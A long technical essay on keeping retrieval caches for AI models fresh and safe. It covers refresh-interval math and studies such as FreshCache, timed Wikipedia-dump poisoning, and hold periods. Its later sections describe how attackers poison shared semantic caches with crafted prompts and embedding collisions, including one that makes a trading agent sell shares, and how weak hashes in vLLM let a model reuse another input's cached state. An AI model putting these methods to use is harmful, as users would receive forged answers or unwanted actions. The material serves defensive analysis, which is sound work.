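Now suppose the system refreshes its copy at a fixed interval I. The age of the copy rises from 0 to I and then drops back to 0. The average share of time for which the copy is current is the average of e^(−λt) over one interval:

F = (1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

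Cho and Garcia-Molina report this result in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*. They worked on a copy of 42 million web pages at Stanford.

Take a page with a half-life of 15 hours and a system that refreshes it once a day. Then λI = 0.693 × 24/15 = 1.109, and e^(−1.109) = 0.330, so

F = (1 − 0.330) / 1.109 = 0.604

The copy is current about 60% of the time, but just before each refresh the chance that it is current is only 33%. A page with this half-life changes about every 22 hours on average. Refreshing the copy about that often still leaves it wrong for well over a third of the time, because some changes come soon after a refresh and the copy then stays wrong until the next one.

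Higher accuracy requires much more frequent refreshes. The copy needs a refresh about every 10 hours to be current 80% of the time, every 4.6 hours for 90%, and every 2.2 hours for 95%. When λI is small, the copy is wrong roughly λI/2 of the time, so halving the error takes about twice as many fetches.

Cho and Garcia-Molina compared the model with real pages by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every 10 days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the formula's prediction. But daily downloads were too infrequent to measure how often the fastest-changing pages changed, and four months was too short to measure the slowest.

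Some pages may change on a regular schedule, which the model doesn't allow for. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a large study by Brewington and Cybenko in which most edits fell within American working hours, Monday to Friday. A copy made on Friday evening may therefore stay correct for longer than the formula suggests, and one made on Monday morning may become outdated sooner.

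The grant page is an extreme case because it changes every October. An average rate would spread that change evenly over the year, giving a half-life of about 250 days. An operator using that rate would have little reason to check more often in autumn. One who knows the agency's calendar can do better by checking every day in October and rarely in spring.

### Where extra refreshes help most

Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that when refreshes are limited, giving most of them to the pages that change most often can be wasteful. They considered a system that can refresh only one of two pages, once a day. One page changes nine times a day and the other changes once a day. After a refresh, the copy of the fast page is out of date again within a few hours, whereas the copy of the slow page may stay current until the evening. They estimated that refreshing the slow page gains nine times as much up-to-date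 time.

In their second example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and share a total of five refreshes a day.

| Way of sharing out the refreshes | Refreshes per day, from the slowest page to the fastest | Average share of time current |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to change rate | 0.33, 0.67, 1.00, 1.33, 1.67 | 31.7% |
| Equally | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 36.5% |
| Best possible | 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14, 0 | 37.4% |

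The best schedule never refreshes the page that changes fastest. Refreshing every page equally often is almost as good, and Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that when pages change at different rates, this works better than refreshing each page in proportion to how often it changes.

A retrieval system that stops refreshing a page shouldn't keep answering from its old copy. If a page changes too fast to cache, the system can fetch it live whenever someone asks about it, as AWS recommends for prices. The calculation also treats every page as equally important. One wrong grant deadline can harm a resident far more than a dozen outdated headlines, so an operator may have good reason to check the grant page more often than the table suggests.

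In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) tested scheduled refreshes on a simulated company whose staff, software licences, prices and contracts changed from day to day. Their system refreshed staff and licence records daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. They asked an AI agent 180 questions and counted the answers that had been true at the last refresh but no longer were.

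| Refreshes | Outdated answers, 1 day after building the cache | Outdated answers, 28 days after building the cache |
|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 7 | 4 |
| None | 7 | 45 |

Without refreshes, the share of correct answers at 28 days fell from 65% to 37%. With refreshes, a cache built four weeks earlier did no worse than one built the day before. Singh and colleagues conclude that a cache's age, counted from when it was first built, doesn't predict how outdated its answers are. The time since its last refresh still matters.

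At 28 days, all four outdated answers under scheduled refresh involved prices. The copies of contract terms were much older, at 29 days, but caused no errors because contracts rarely changed. Staff and licence records changed often but caused no errors because the system refreshed them every day. These results fit the approximation λI/2, in which the error depends on the product of the change rate λ and the refresh interval I. They also support the researchers' advice to measure how often each kind of record changes before choosing its TTL.

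The data were synthetic and the tests used a single model. No public source gives how often such companies change their prices, so Singh and colleagues set the rate by their own judgement. A different rate could have moved the errors to another kind of record, but turning refreshes off would probably still have had a large effect.

### From an acceptable risk to a TTL

In practice, developers often choose TTLs by rough category. In *ToolCaching*, Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that using one TTL for everything is either wasteful or unsafe. Their system defaults to 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 seconds for the results of calculations and 3,600 seconds for static knowledge, and it never reuses the result of a command such as sending a message. A language model sorts the requests with nearly 90% accuracy, but if it mistakes a live reading for static knowledge, the system will keep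 that reading for an hour instead of a minute. The defaults are also estimates. An encyclopedia entry expires after an hour, although Zhai and colleagues note that it may stay valid for weeks.

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) derives the time limit from the risk that the operator will accept. Its system, FreshCache, stores finished answers, the lists of web addresses that searches return, and the text of pages. Reusing an answer saves all the work. Reusing a list saves only the search, since the system still has to fetch the pages and write a new answer. Reusing a page saves one download.

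Each store has its own error budget, the highest acceptable chance that an item in it is out of date. The budget is 10% for answers, 20% for lists and 35% for pages. Answers have the strictest limit because they go straight to the user, whereas the model reads a stored page alongside others that may be more recent.

Mansoor and colleagues measured how fast web pages change. They collected 8,072 questions and sorted them into five classes, from timeless facts to real-time information such as traffic. They ran a web search for each question, downloaded the top pages, and downloaded them again after about 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days. They counted a page as changed if the hash of its main text was different. They fitted half-lives of 3 hours for fast-changing subjects such as live scores, 15 hours for medium ones such as financial news, 16 days for slow ones such as company policies,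 and 22 days for timeless facts.

FreshCache estimates the risk of reusing an item of age t as

risk = 1 − 2^(−mt/h)

The multiplier m is 1.5 for answers, 1.2 for lists and 1 for pages. Setting the risk equal to the budget ε and solving for t gives the longest time for which the system may reuse the item:

t = (h/m) · log₂( 1/(1 − ε) )

For answers, this is (h/1.5) × log₂(1/0.90), or about a tenth of the half-life. With the published half-lives, the limits are as follows.

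| Stored item | Fast | Medium | Slow | Timeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (10% budget) | 18 minutes | 1.5 hours | 39 hours | 2.2 days |
| List of addresses (20%) | 48 minutes | 4 hours | 4.3 days | 5.9 days |
| Page text (35%) | 1.9 hours | 9.3 hours | 9.9 days | 13.7 days |

FreshCache never stores real-time information. When an answer is too old to reuse, the system can use the stored list instead. If the list is also too old, the system searches again but may still reuse some pages.

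The multiplier for answers, m, may be too low. If an answer relies on n pages that change independently, the chance that at least one of them has changed is 1 − 2^(−nt/h), so m should equal n. An answer based on three medium pages would then have a limit of about 45 minutes instead of 1.5 hours. Mansoor and colleagues chose a multiplier of 1.5 by judgement, and varying it from 1 to 2 made little difference to their results.

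### How FreshCache compared with fixed TTLs

For the main test, Mansoor and colleagues added paraphrases, for a total of 31,201 questions. They then simulated several caches and compared them using the pages as they were 24 hours after the first download. The error rate below is the share of reused items for which an underlying page had changed.

| System | How it limits reuse | Error rate | Searches avoided |
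|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticTTL | One TTL per class, for answers only | 14.9% | 72% |
| TieredFixedTTL | FreshCache's three stores, with fixed TTLs based on the half-lives | 23.1% | 99% |
| vCache | A learned similarity threshold for each stored question | 7.2% | 47% |
| SCALM | Groups of similar questions, favouring popular ones | 5.2% | 96% |
| FreshCache, rule-based | The formula above | 3.3% | 98% |
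| FreshCache, learned | A small neural network that estimates the risk | 0.1% | 97% |

The rule-based version is effectively a set of fixed TTLs, one for each cell of the earlier table, because its formula depends only on the class of question, the kind of item and the age. It differs from TieredFixedTTL mostly in how long those TTLs are, so its advantage is not evidence against fixed TTLs. If a system reuses answers for a full half-life, as TieredFixedTTL appears to, the chance that an answer has changed reaches 50% by the end of that period. The comparison supports shorter limits and a way of calculating them, and any system that already uses TTLs could adopt both.

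The 3.3% result comes from a stricter test than the published half-lives would suggest, because Mansoor and colleagues fitted the half-lives for that run to only the first hour of changes and then tested them on the 24-hour data. When they fitted and tested on the same data, the error rate was 1.4%. Half-lives guessed in advance had a lower error rate than the fitted ones at 24 hours (2.2% against 3.3%) but a much higher one at one hour (8.2% against 2.6%). An hour of observation is evidently too short to predict a day of changes.

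The learned version uses 25 inputs, including how often a site's pages change and what type of answer the question calls for. It can therefore reuse a stable answer on a fast-moving subject, which the rule-based version can't. Its 0.1% figure is less impressive than it looks because the comparison covers all 31,201 questions, apparently including the 70% of question groups that the researchers used to train the network.

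The learned version did badly on other sets of questions. EvolvingQA contains 43,453 question-answer pairs, and the answer had changed in 23% of them. The learned version reused 15.6% of the stored answers, and 29.2% of those were wrong when a new search would have given the right one. Reusing answers at random should have given an error rate of about 23%. On DailyQA, which covers sport, finance and current events, the learned version rated almost every answer too risky and reused practically none. The rule-based version reused 25.1% there and was wrong 16.3% of the time, well above its 10% error budget. Mansoor and colleagues recommend the rule-based version for unfamiliar questions, but an operator would still need to measure how often its own sources change before relying on any of these limits.

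### Changed pages and wrong answers

A changed page doesn't always make a stored answer wrong. Mansoor and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to classify 396 cases in which a page had changed within 24 hours. It classified only 34.3% of the changes as ones that would have made a stored answer false. The rest were changes such as new banners or view counters. Without the real-time pages, which FreshCache never stores, the share falls to about 25%. For timeless facts it was 1 change in 22, so the 22-day half-life mostly reflects routine edits that leave the facts unchanged.

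A TTL based on page changes is therefore often shorter than it needs to be. A stronger model could probably separate important changes from trivial ones more reliably, and an operator could then fit half-lives to the important ones alone. On the grant page, for example, the model could track the date and ignore the rest.

The error rate also leaves out a more serious mistake, reusing material from a different question. FreshCache can reuse an answer when two questions have a similarity as low as 0.40, if a check finds no mismatch between the names in them. In a test of 20 pairs of unrelated or subtly different questions, similarity alone would have allowed reuse for all 20 pairs, and the name check blocked 15. One pair that passed was "Who did King Oedipus marry?" and "Which Beatle produced Life of Brian?", with a similarity of 0.948. The threshold for reusing lists of addresses is only 0.35,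 and there is no name check.

The detailed results suggest that this happened on a large scale. In the run for medium-speed subjects, FreshCache handled 7,626 questions, including paraphrases of about 2,000 different ones. It reused a stored list 7,582 times and ran only 44 new searches. If the cache started empty, as Mansoor and colleagues state, those 44 searches supplied the addresses for nearly 2,000 different questions, and many of the lists can't have been relevant. Under the published half-lives, a system also couldn't have reused such lists after four hours. The figure of 98% of searches avoided is therefore a poor guide to what a working system could save, but the formula for choosing a TTL doesn't depend on it.

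For 250 questions, the researchers directly compared answers written from the original pages with answers written from the same pages a day later. Of the reused answers, 95.6% were still correct. But that comparison used each question's own pages, so it didn't test for mix-ups between questions.

### Revalidation on real websites

FreshCache was also meant to revalidate pages whose risk was slightly over the budget. To test this, Mansoor and colleagues fetched pages from 149 live web addresses. Only 53 supplied an ETag or modification date that the system could send back to check for changes. Six of those 53 servers (11.3%) replied that the page had not changed, and nearly all the others sent the whole page again. The average revalidation request took 565 milliseconds, compared with a median of 915 for an ordinary download, so revalidation saved little time.

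A server that sends the whole page again still gives the system an up-to-date copy. The system can compare the hash of the new text with the old hash and, if they match, keep its stored chunks and embeddings. Poor support for revalidation therefore means that checking transfers more data, but it doesn't make checking less accurate. The sample was small, though, and some of the pages may have changed between the two requests.

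Some sites can't be measured this way. Many live scoreboards refused the researchers' automated downloads, which at first made fast-changing subjects look more stable than those that change at a medium rate. Because of these refusals, the 30-second half-life for real-time information is an assumption. An operator that estimates change rates from its own crawls should count refused downloads separately, because a page it can't read may otherwise look like one that never changes.

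### Edits that are timed to deceive

All of these change rates come from ordinary edits, which aren't timed around cache refreshes, but an attacker can time an edit to coincide with one. Suppose a system refreshes the grant page every day at noon, and someone with a stolen password changes the deadline to 15 May at 11:55 and restores it at 12:05. The page is wrong for ten minutes, but the cached copy is wrong for 24 hours, until the next refresh.

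The formula doesn't detect the forgery, because it estimates risk from the time since the last refresh. At 12:01 the forged copy is one minute old, so its estimated risk is almost zero. If the system classes the page as slow-changing, it can reuse an answer based on that copy for the next 39 hours. A shorter TTL would remove the forged date sooner, but it would also give the attacker more refreshes to target.

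## Should a system use new data at once or wait?

Waiting before using new data can protect a system from poisoned records, because people often find and undo a false edit some time after it appears. The ten-minute forgery at noon would have failed if the system had checked the page again before using the new date. But when the agency really does move its deadline, a system that waits keeps giving residents the outdated one.

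### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described the timed edit as a way to poison training data and called it frontrunning. Their example was Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers from downloading the live site and instead offers complete copies, called dumps. If the dump software copies an article before an editor removes a false sentence, that sentence stays in the dump permanently, even if the live article is corrected within minutes.

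At the time, English Wikipedia produced dumps on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published live progress statistics, and the pace hardly changed from one dump to the next. An attacker could therefore estimate when the software would reach article i:

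tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

t₀ is the start of the current dump, and "prev" marks the corresponding times in the previous dump. If the software reached an article six hours into the previous dump, it would probably reach that article about six hours into the current one.

The dumps didn't record when the software had copied each article, but Carlini and colleagues estimated the times from Wikipedia's public record of edits. The software must have copied an article after the last edit that the dump contains and before the first edit that it lacks. For a rarely edited article, those edits may be days apart, but the articles copied just before and after it narrow the range. The estimates of past copying times were accurate to within 27 minutes on average, and most predictions for the next dump were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

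The attacker has to make the edit before the article is copied, but close enough to the copy that nobody undoes it first. In 18 months of English Wikipedia edits, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. Combining this with the timing errors, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get a false edit into the dump for 6.5% of articles. The same analysis for 35 other languages gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%. Of those Wikipedias, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller sites have more predictable dumps.

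The researchers calculated these figures without making any edits themselves. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, which would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of it at once. But an attacker may need only one article to mislead a retrieval system, and for a single article the estimate may be too low. The researchers assumed only one attempt and counted it as a failure whenever they couldn't be sure that the edit would come before the copy.

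### Random order and a waiting period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when the software will reach a particular one. They put the average time before an editor reverts vandalism at 2.5 hours. If the dump takes 24 hours, the share of articles protected is

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 89.5%

That leaves about 10% exposed. This figure isn't directly comparable with the original 6.5%, because the 6.5% takes account of the attacker's timing errors and the 89.5% doesn't. An attacker with perfect timing could alter almost any article in a predictable dump, but only about one in ten if the order were random. The protection is weaker if the attacker uses several accounts to put the false text back each time an editor removes it.

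The other remedy is a hold period. Wikipedia would copy the articles, wait, apply any reversions that trusted editors made in the meantime, and only then release the dump. According to the researchers' data, extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of reverted edits caught in time from 50% to 90%. The reversions would have to come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete true statements from the copy.

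### How long false edits last

The 90% figure is probably optimistic. It covers only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so it leaves out false edits that nobody noticed. The researchers also identified reversions from editors' comments and assumed that each one undid the edit immediately before it. When the false edit was older, this assumption made the response look faster than it was.

Other measurements suggest slower responses. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined newcomers' edits to articles. Among edits that another editor reverted within 48 hours, the median delay was 105 minutes. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md* (2026), the Wikimedia developer xcollazo counted reversions on all of the foundation's wikis since they began. Only 55% came within 48 hours and 70% within 30 days, while 13% took more than a year. That count includes every return to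 an earlier version of a page, whether or not the edit was false, and on many small dictionary sites nearly all of the reversions came in a later month than the edit. It is therefore weak evidence about vandalism on English Wikipedia, but it shows that the measured delay depends heavily on which edits are counted.

Errors that look credible can go uncorrected for years. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) tracked 762 problematic citations of retracted research. The median time to correction was 1,344 days (about 3.7 years), and 278 citations were still uncorrected when the study ended. No practical hold period would have caught most of these citations.

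There is even less evidence for other sites. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments survive on Reddit, but they expect them to last longer on niche forums than in heavily moderated communities. They also note that search indexes lag behind the live web. This lag works like a hold period if moderators remove a comment before the search engine indexes it, but it keeps the false text in search results if they remove the comment afterwards.

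### What Wikipedia has changed since

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published. The foundation has made dumps only once a month since January 2026 and now recommends files from a new process, according to the public task tracker entry *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026). The new process uses an internal table that holds the current version of every page and updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). The formula that predicted when the software would reach each article therefore probably doesn't work for the new files.

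The old process still exists, however. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks its text dumps as deprecated, but staff wrote in January that they had no plan to remove the job that produces the articles-only file. Neither the task entries nor the downloads page mentions random order or a hold period, and a monthly schedule is still easy to predict. The new files come with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), but these don't expose a false edit that was already in the file.

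An operator who needs newer text can use Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, which supplies the latest version of any article on request or streams every change as it happens. A system that follows the stream will receive a false edit almost immediately, but will also receive its reversion.

### What a shorter TTL does

Suppose a false edit stays on a page for a time D, and the system fetches the page at a fixed interval T that is longer than D. If the edit comes at a random moment, the chance that a fetch falls while it is live is D/T. The copy then stays wrong until the next fetch, which is a time T later. The average time for which one false edit makes the copy wrong is therefore

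(D/T) × T = D

The interval T cancels out because a shorter TTL makes the system more likely to pick up a false edit but also removes the edit sooner. This also holds when D is longer than T, since the system then makes an average of D/T fetches while the edit is live, and each one keeps the copy wrong for a time T.

An attacker who knows the schedule can edit the page just before a fetch. The system then always picks up the false text, and its copy stays wrong for all of T. The table shows results for an edit that is live for five minutes.

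| | Fetch every 24 hours | Fetch every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking up a randomly timed edit | 0.35% (1 in 288) | 8.3% (1 in 12) |
| Time the copy then stays wrong | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Average time wrong per randomly timed edit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time wrong per edit made just before a fetch | 24 hours | 1 hour |

A shorter TTL therefore makes no difference on average against vandals who ignore the refresh schedule, but it limits the damage from each edit by an attacker who follows it. To keep an hourly copy wrong all day, the attacker has to make 24 well-timed edits instead of the one needed for a daily copy, and each edit gives somebody another chance to notice. But the system also has to fetch the page 24 times as often.

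Fetching at random times is a less demanding defence. If the system fetches the page once a day at an unpredictable moment, a five-minute edit has a 1 in 288 chance of being caught in the copy, whenever the attacker makes it. The average time the copy is wrong falls from 24 hours back to about five minutes. The uneven gaps between fetches make the copy slightly less up to date. Under the half-life model, a page with a half-life of 15 hours would be current 57% of the time instead of 60%.

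Random timing doesn't help if the attacker controls the agency's web server. The attacker can then recognise the system's crawler and send the false page only to it, while human visitors see the correct one. The calculation also leaves out saved answers, which can outlast the copy.

### What a one-day hold costs

Under a hold period, the system keeps answering from the old version of a page until the new version has stayed up at its source for a set time. Even a one-hour hold would block the ten-minute forgery of the grant page. On Wikipedia, the system can read the page's history to see what happened during the wait, but on an ordinary website it can only visit again. An attacker who can predict the second visit can put the false date back just before it, so that visit should also come at an unpredictable time.

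A hold costs little for pages that rarely change and a lot for pages that change often. With FreshCache's half-lives for financial news (15 hours) and company policies (16 days), the chance that a page has changed again after a one-day hold is

15-hour half-life: 1 − 2^(−24/15) = 67%

16-day half-life: 1 − 2^(−1/16) = 4%

With a one-day wait, about two-thirds of the financial pages would be out of date by the time the system began to use them, but only about one in 25 of the policy pages. Going by the Wikipedia data, the wait would catch around 90% of the false edits that somebody eventually reverts. These figures are only illustrative, because the half-lives come from a general sample of web pages and the reversion times from Wikipedia. The wait would probably lead to fewer wrong answers than the two-thirds figure suggests, since most of the changes in the FreshCache study wouldn't have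 made a stored answer false.

The exact rule matters too. If the system accepts only a version that has stayed completely unchanged for a time H, each new edit restarts the clock. For a page with change rate λ, the average time from one change until some version has lasted that long is

(e^(λH) − 1) / λ

With a 15-hour half-life and a one-day hold, this comes to about 44 hours. The hold that Carlini and colleagues proposed avoids the problem, because it accepts yesterday's text and removes only what trusted editors have since reverted. But it requires a page history and a list of trusted editors, and most websites publish neither.

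An operator could also hold back only the edits that look risky. Wikimedia Enterprise (2023) supplies a score with each new version of an article that estimates the risk of reversion. A system could use low-risk versions at once and delay the others. However, Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* describes such data as context for reusers and warns that it doesn't determine which edits are good or bad. If an established account changed a digit in a date, the edit might well get a low score.

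For the grant page, which changes once a year, a one-day hold would normally keep the old deadline in use for one extra day. That hardly matters in October, but it could matter a great deal if the agency changed the date one day before the deadline.

### Minimum ages for software packages

Software developers face a similar choice. Most programs rely on packages, code that other people maintain and publish through registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A new version becomes available within seconds, and automated tools may install it before anyone has looked at it. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can therefore spread malicious code to thousands of projects.

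In November 2025 the developer William Woodruff argued that projects should ignore any package version younger than a set age, a rule he called a dependency cooldown. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison summarises his argument that an attack often has only a few hours before somebody spots it and the registry withdraws the package. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. Datadog Security Labs estimates that even a one-day wait would have stopped malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript package, from spreading. Like the Wikipedia figures, this evidence covers only discovered attacks.

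Developers adopted the idea quickly. The JavaScript tools pnpm and Yarn added a minimum-age setting in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. The main Python and Ruby installers had one by mid-2026. The length of the wait and the exceptions vary widely.

| Tool | Wait | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, a code editor, when it updates extensions automatically | 2 hours by default | Extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip the wait, as do manual updates |
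| Dependabot, which proposes package updates | 3 days by default | Security updates skip the wait |
| Debian Linux, moving packages from "unstable" to "testing" | 2 to 10 days | Depends on urgency and on whether the package has tests |
| Snyk, a security service, when it proposes upgrades | 21 days | Users can't change it |
| Hex, for the Elixir language | Set by the user | Ends early if the installed version is withdrawn or has a security warning |

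Waiting usually does less harm with a software package than with a fact. Last month's version of a package normally still works, so a project that waits misses only new features and fixes, but a fact such as last year's deadline may now be wrong.

Package registries also record the upload time themselves, so an attacker can't make a new version look old. Tools that rely on another date lose this protection. Dependabot's check on GitHub Actions, which are automated scripts on the code-hosting site GitHub, uses the date a developer committed the code instead of its release date. A version that someone wrote 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day rule. A web page's "last updated" date is no safer, so a retrieval system should start the wait when its own crawler first sees the new text.

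*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to use the new version first and discover any problems. This is a serious weakness of waiting if users find most attacks, but a smaller one if security companies find them by inspecting new releases. For web pages, readers of the live page are the most likely to notice a false edit, and they will still see it while a retrieval system waits. But if more people ask an assistant instead of opening the page, fewer readers will be able to notice false edits.

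### Urgent corrections and removals

A hold delays genuine corrections as well as forgeries. Suppose the agency corrects the date on its page from 25 March to 15 March. Under a strict one-day hold, the system would keep giving 25 March after the agency had withdrawn it.

Hex's exception for packages suggests a better rule. The system should stop relying on a version as soon as its publisher withdraws it, even if the replacement still has to wait. Until the hold ends, the assistant could tell the resident that the page changed today, give both dates and advise her to confirm with the agency. If she can't reach anyone, the earlier date is safer to follow.

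An exception for urgent corrections lets attackers avoid the hold, because they can present a forgery as a correction, as Lu and colleagues did. The exception should depend on evidence from outside the text, such as a valid signature or a telephone call to the agency. Exempting a trusted publisher altogether, as VS Code does for three companies, removes the wait even when a thief has that publisher's password.

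Cargo, Rust's package manager, has a narrower exception in its trial version. A developer who needs a new release at once has to request that exact version, and Cargo records the choice. An operator could likewise approve one new version of the grant page after calling the agency, while keeping the hold on later edits and other pages.

Fast removal is also risky, because an attacker who can trigger it can make a correct page disappear from the answers. The operator should limit who can order a removal and store the withdrawn text where users' searches can't reach it, so staff can restore it if the order was false. A genuine removal also has to cover every passage, embedding and saved answer that came from the page.

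## Can the cache itself be poisoned?

A saved answer can be false even when every page behind it is correct and up to date. In a shared semantic cache, one user's question can determine the answer that others receive. Suppose an attacker asks for the heating-grant deadline and adds text that leads the model to reply "15 May", and the system saves that reply. The resident's question is close enough in meaning to match the attacker's, so the system gives her "15 May" without running the model.

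The attacker hasn't touched the agency's page, the stored copy or the index. The page's hash still matches and its signature is still valid, but neither check covers the saved answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) that a poisoned saved answer is more serious than a false document in the corpus, because no model processes the answer before the user reads it.

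Older caches have a similar weakness. In DNS cache poisoning, an attacker gets a server to store a false network address for a website, and the server then sends other people there. In web cache poisoning, a shared cache stores a harmful response and serves it to later visitors. Wu and colleagues blame both on a lack of access control and verification. Unlike a DNS server, which looks up an exact name, a semantic cache also matches rewordings. When Wu and colleagues poisoned 20 questions in GPTCache with the simplest form of their attack and tried 20 rewordings of each, 95.7% of the rewordings returned the false answer.

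### An ordinary user against four caches

Wu and colleagues assume an attacker with only a normal account, who can send questions and read the replies. The attacker can therefore ask the target question to check whether a false answer is in place. The attacker can't see or edit the cache and, in the simplest version, doesn't know which embedding model it uses.

GPTCache first finds the five stored questions with the closest embeddings, then uses a second model to compare the texts. The cloud services from AWS, Microsoft (Azure) and Alibaba use one model for both steps. The tests used a similarity threshold of 0.75 for AWS and 0.8 for the other three caches.

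The attacker's question must make the model give the false answer and be the closest match when someone else asks the target question. In 500 attempts per case, each with 1,000 other questions in the cache, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on GPTCache, 82% on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba. On a version of GPTCache that stores generated images, the success rate was 81%.

The researchers ran the cloud tests on their own installations, with other questions drawn at random from public datasets, so few of those were probably about the same subject as the target. When the researchers filled a cache with questions closer to the target, the attack succeeded less often because a genuine entry could outrank the attacker's. The number of cached questions made little difference. Raising the threshold stopped the attack only above 0.95, where the cache would also reject many legitimate rewordings.

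Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised a warning in its documentation. AWS and Microsoft were still investigating when the study came out.

### What a ten-second time limit does

Alibaba's cache deletes each answer after 10 seconds by default. AWS and Azure recommend a time limit but set no default, so Wu and colleagues applied the 10-second limit to them too. The attack still reached the success rates above, because a time limit doesn't prevent a poisoned answer from entering the cache.

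If cached answers expire after T seconds, the attacker has to renew a false answer about 86,400/T times to keep it available all day. A 10-second limit requires 8,640 renewals, which the researchers estimate would cost about $0.90 a day for questions of 1,000 tokens. The other rows below use the same price per question.

| Time limit | Renewals per day | Cost to the attacker per day |
|---|---|---|
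| 10 seconds | 8,640 | $0.90 |
| 60 seconds | 1,440 | $0.15 |
| 1 hour | 24 | Less than 1 cent |

The shortest limit makes the attack 360 times as expensive as the longest does, but the attack is still very cheap. The number of requests is probably a bigger obstacle than the price. The simulated users in the study could send 40 questions every three hours, or 320 a day, so an attacker under that restriction would need 27 accounts. Wu and colleagues expect attackers to spread their requests over several accounts for this reason.

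After each expiry, whoever asks first determines the next saved answer. On a busy service that will often be a genuine user, and the researchers accept that a false answer may not last there. But expiry also deletes genuine answers that were keeping the attacker out, so a short limit gives the attacker more chances to save a false one. And an attacker may not need a whole day if the false date is in place just after the agency announces the grant.

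A limit this short also makes the cache much less useful. A saved answer helps only if someone asks a similar question within 10 seconds, which may be common during breaking news but must be rare for questions about a heating grant.

### Collisions between unrelated questions

The attacker's question doesn't have to be about the same subject as the user's. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study collisions, in which a cache treats two questions with different meanings as the same. They argue that any cache that matches questions by meaning is vulnerable to such collisions.

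Their argument contrasts semantic caches with cryptographic hashes. If one bit of a file changes, each bit of its hash should flip with a probability of 50%. Nobody can then move a file gradually towards a chosen hash, because every small edit produces an unrelated result. A semantic cache, however, has to give similar embeddings to "When must I file?" and "What is the filing deadline?" so that it can reuse answers. If small edits move an embedding only slightly, an attacker can adjust a text step by step until its embedding is close to that of somebody else's question.

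They also derive a lower bound on wrong matches. Let h be the share of incoming questions that match a stored answer, and r the share for which that answer is right. Then

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − r/h

If an answer suits 2% of questions but the cache returns it for 5%, at least 60% of those matches are wrong, with or without an attacker. When the share of questions that get the answer (h) is no larger than the share it suits (r), this lower bound is zero or less and gives no information. The bound therefore doesn't prove that every semantic cache is vulnerable, and the experiments are much better evidence of vulnerability.

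Zhang, Liu and colleagues took 50 ordinary questions and used software to find text that could be added to a malicious request to make the cache match it to one of them. The cache then returned the planted entry for 86.9% of the ordinary questions on GPTCache, 80.6% on AWS and 88.3% on Azure. Text prepared for one embedding model also worked on a different one 50% to 87% of the time, so keeping the model secret gives only partial protection. Adding a secret string to every question before embedding it lowered the success rate on GPTCache by at most 21 percentage points.

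Collisions can do more damage when an AI agent uses the cache, because the stored entry may contain an action. In one test, each entry held a call to a software tool and its result, and a match let the agent skip its own reasoning. The attack caused a match in 90.6% of tasks and cut the share in which the agent chose the right tool from 93.2% to 8.7%. This is close to the 8.8% expected if every match led the agent to the wrong tool (93.2% × (1 − 0.906)).

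The researchers also staged an attack on a trading agent. A user asked about market news, and the cache returned an entry that sold 5,000 shares from the user's account. ToolCaching's rule never to reuse the result of a command would have prevented this, but it would not protect a user who only wants information, such as a deadline.

### Weak hashes in serving software

Caches that are meant to match exactly can also return the wrong content. The software that runs language models often saves the model's intermediate work on a text or image and reuses it when an input with the same hash arrives. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, found that several popular programs used fast hashes that weren't designed to resist deliberate collisions. Using two processor cores, the researchers found a text with the same hash as another in about 30 minutes, for roughly $0.05. The model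 then worked from the saved state of the wrong text.

vLLM, a widely used program, also hashed an image's pixels without its dimensions, so a stretched, unrecognisable picture of a dog had the same hash as the original. After a moderation system found no dog in the stretched version, it found none in the original either.

These flaws were fairly easy to fix. vLLM's developers added an option to include a random number in the hash, later offered SHA-256 as another option, and changed how the program hashes images. Another program, AIBrix, also adopted random numbers. SHA-256 takes about ten times as long to compute as vLLM's old hash, but that adds only 100 to 200 billionths of a second per token.

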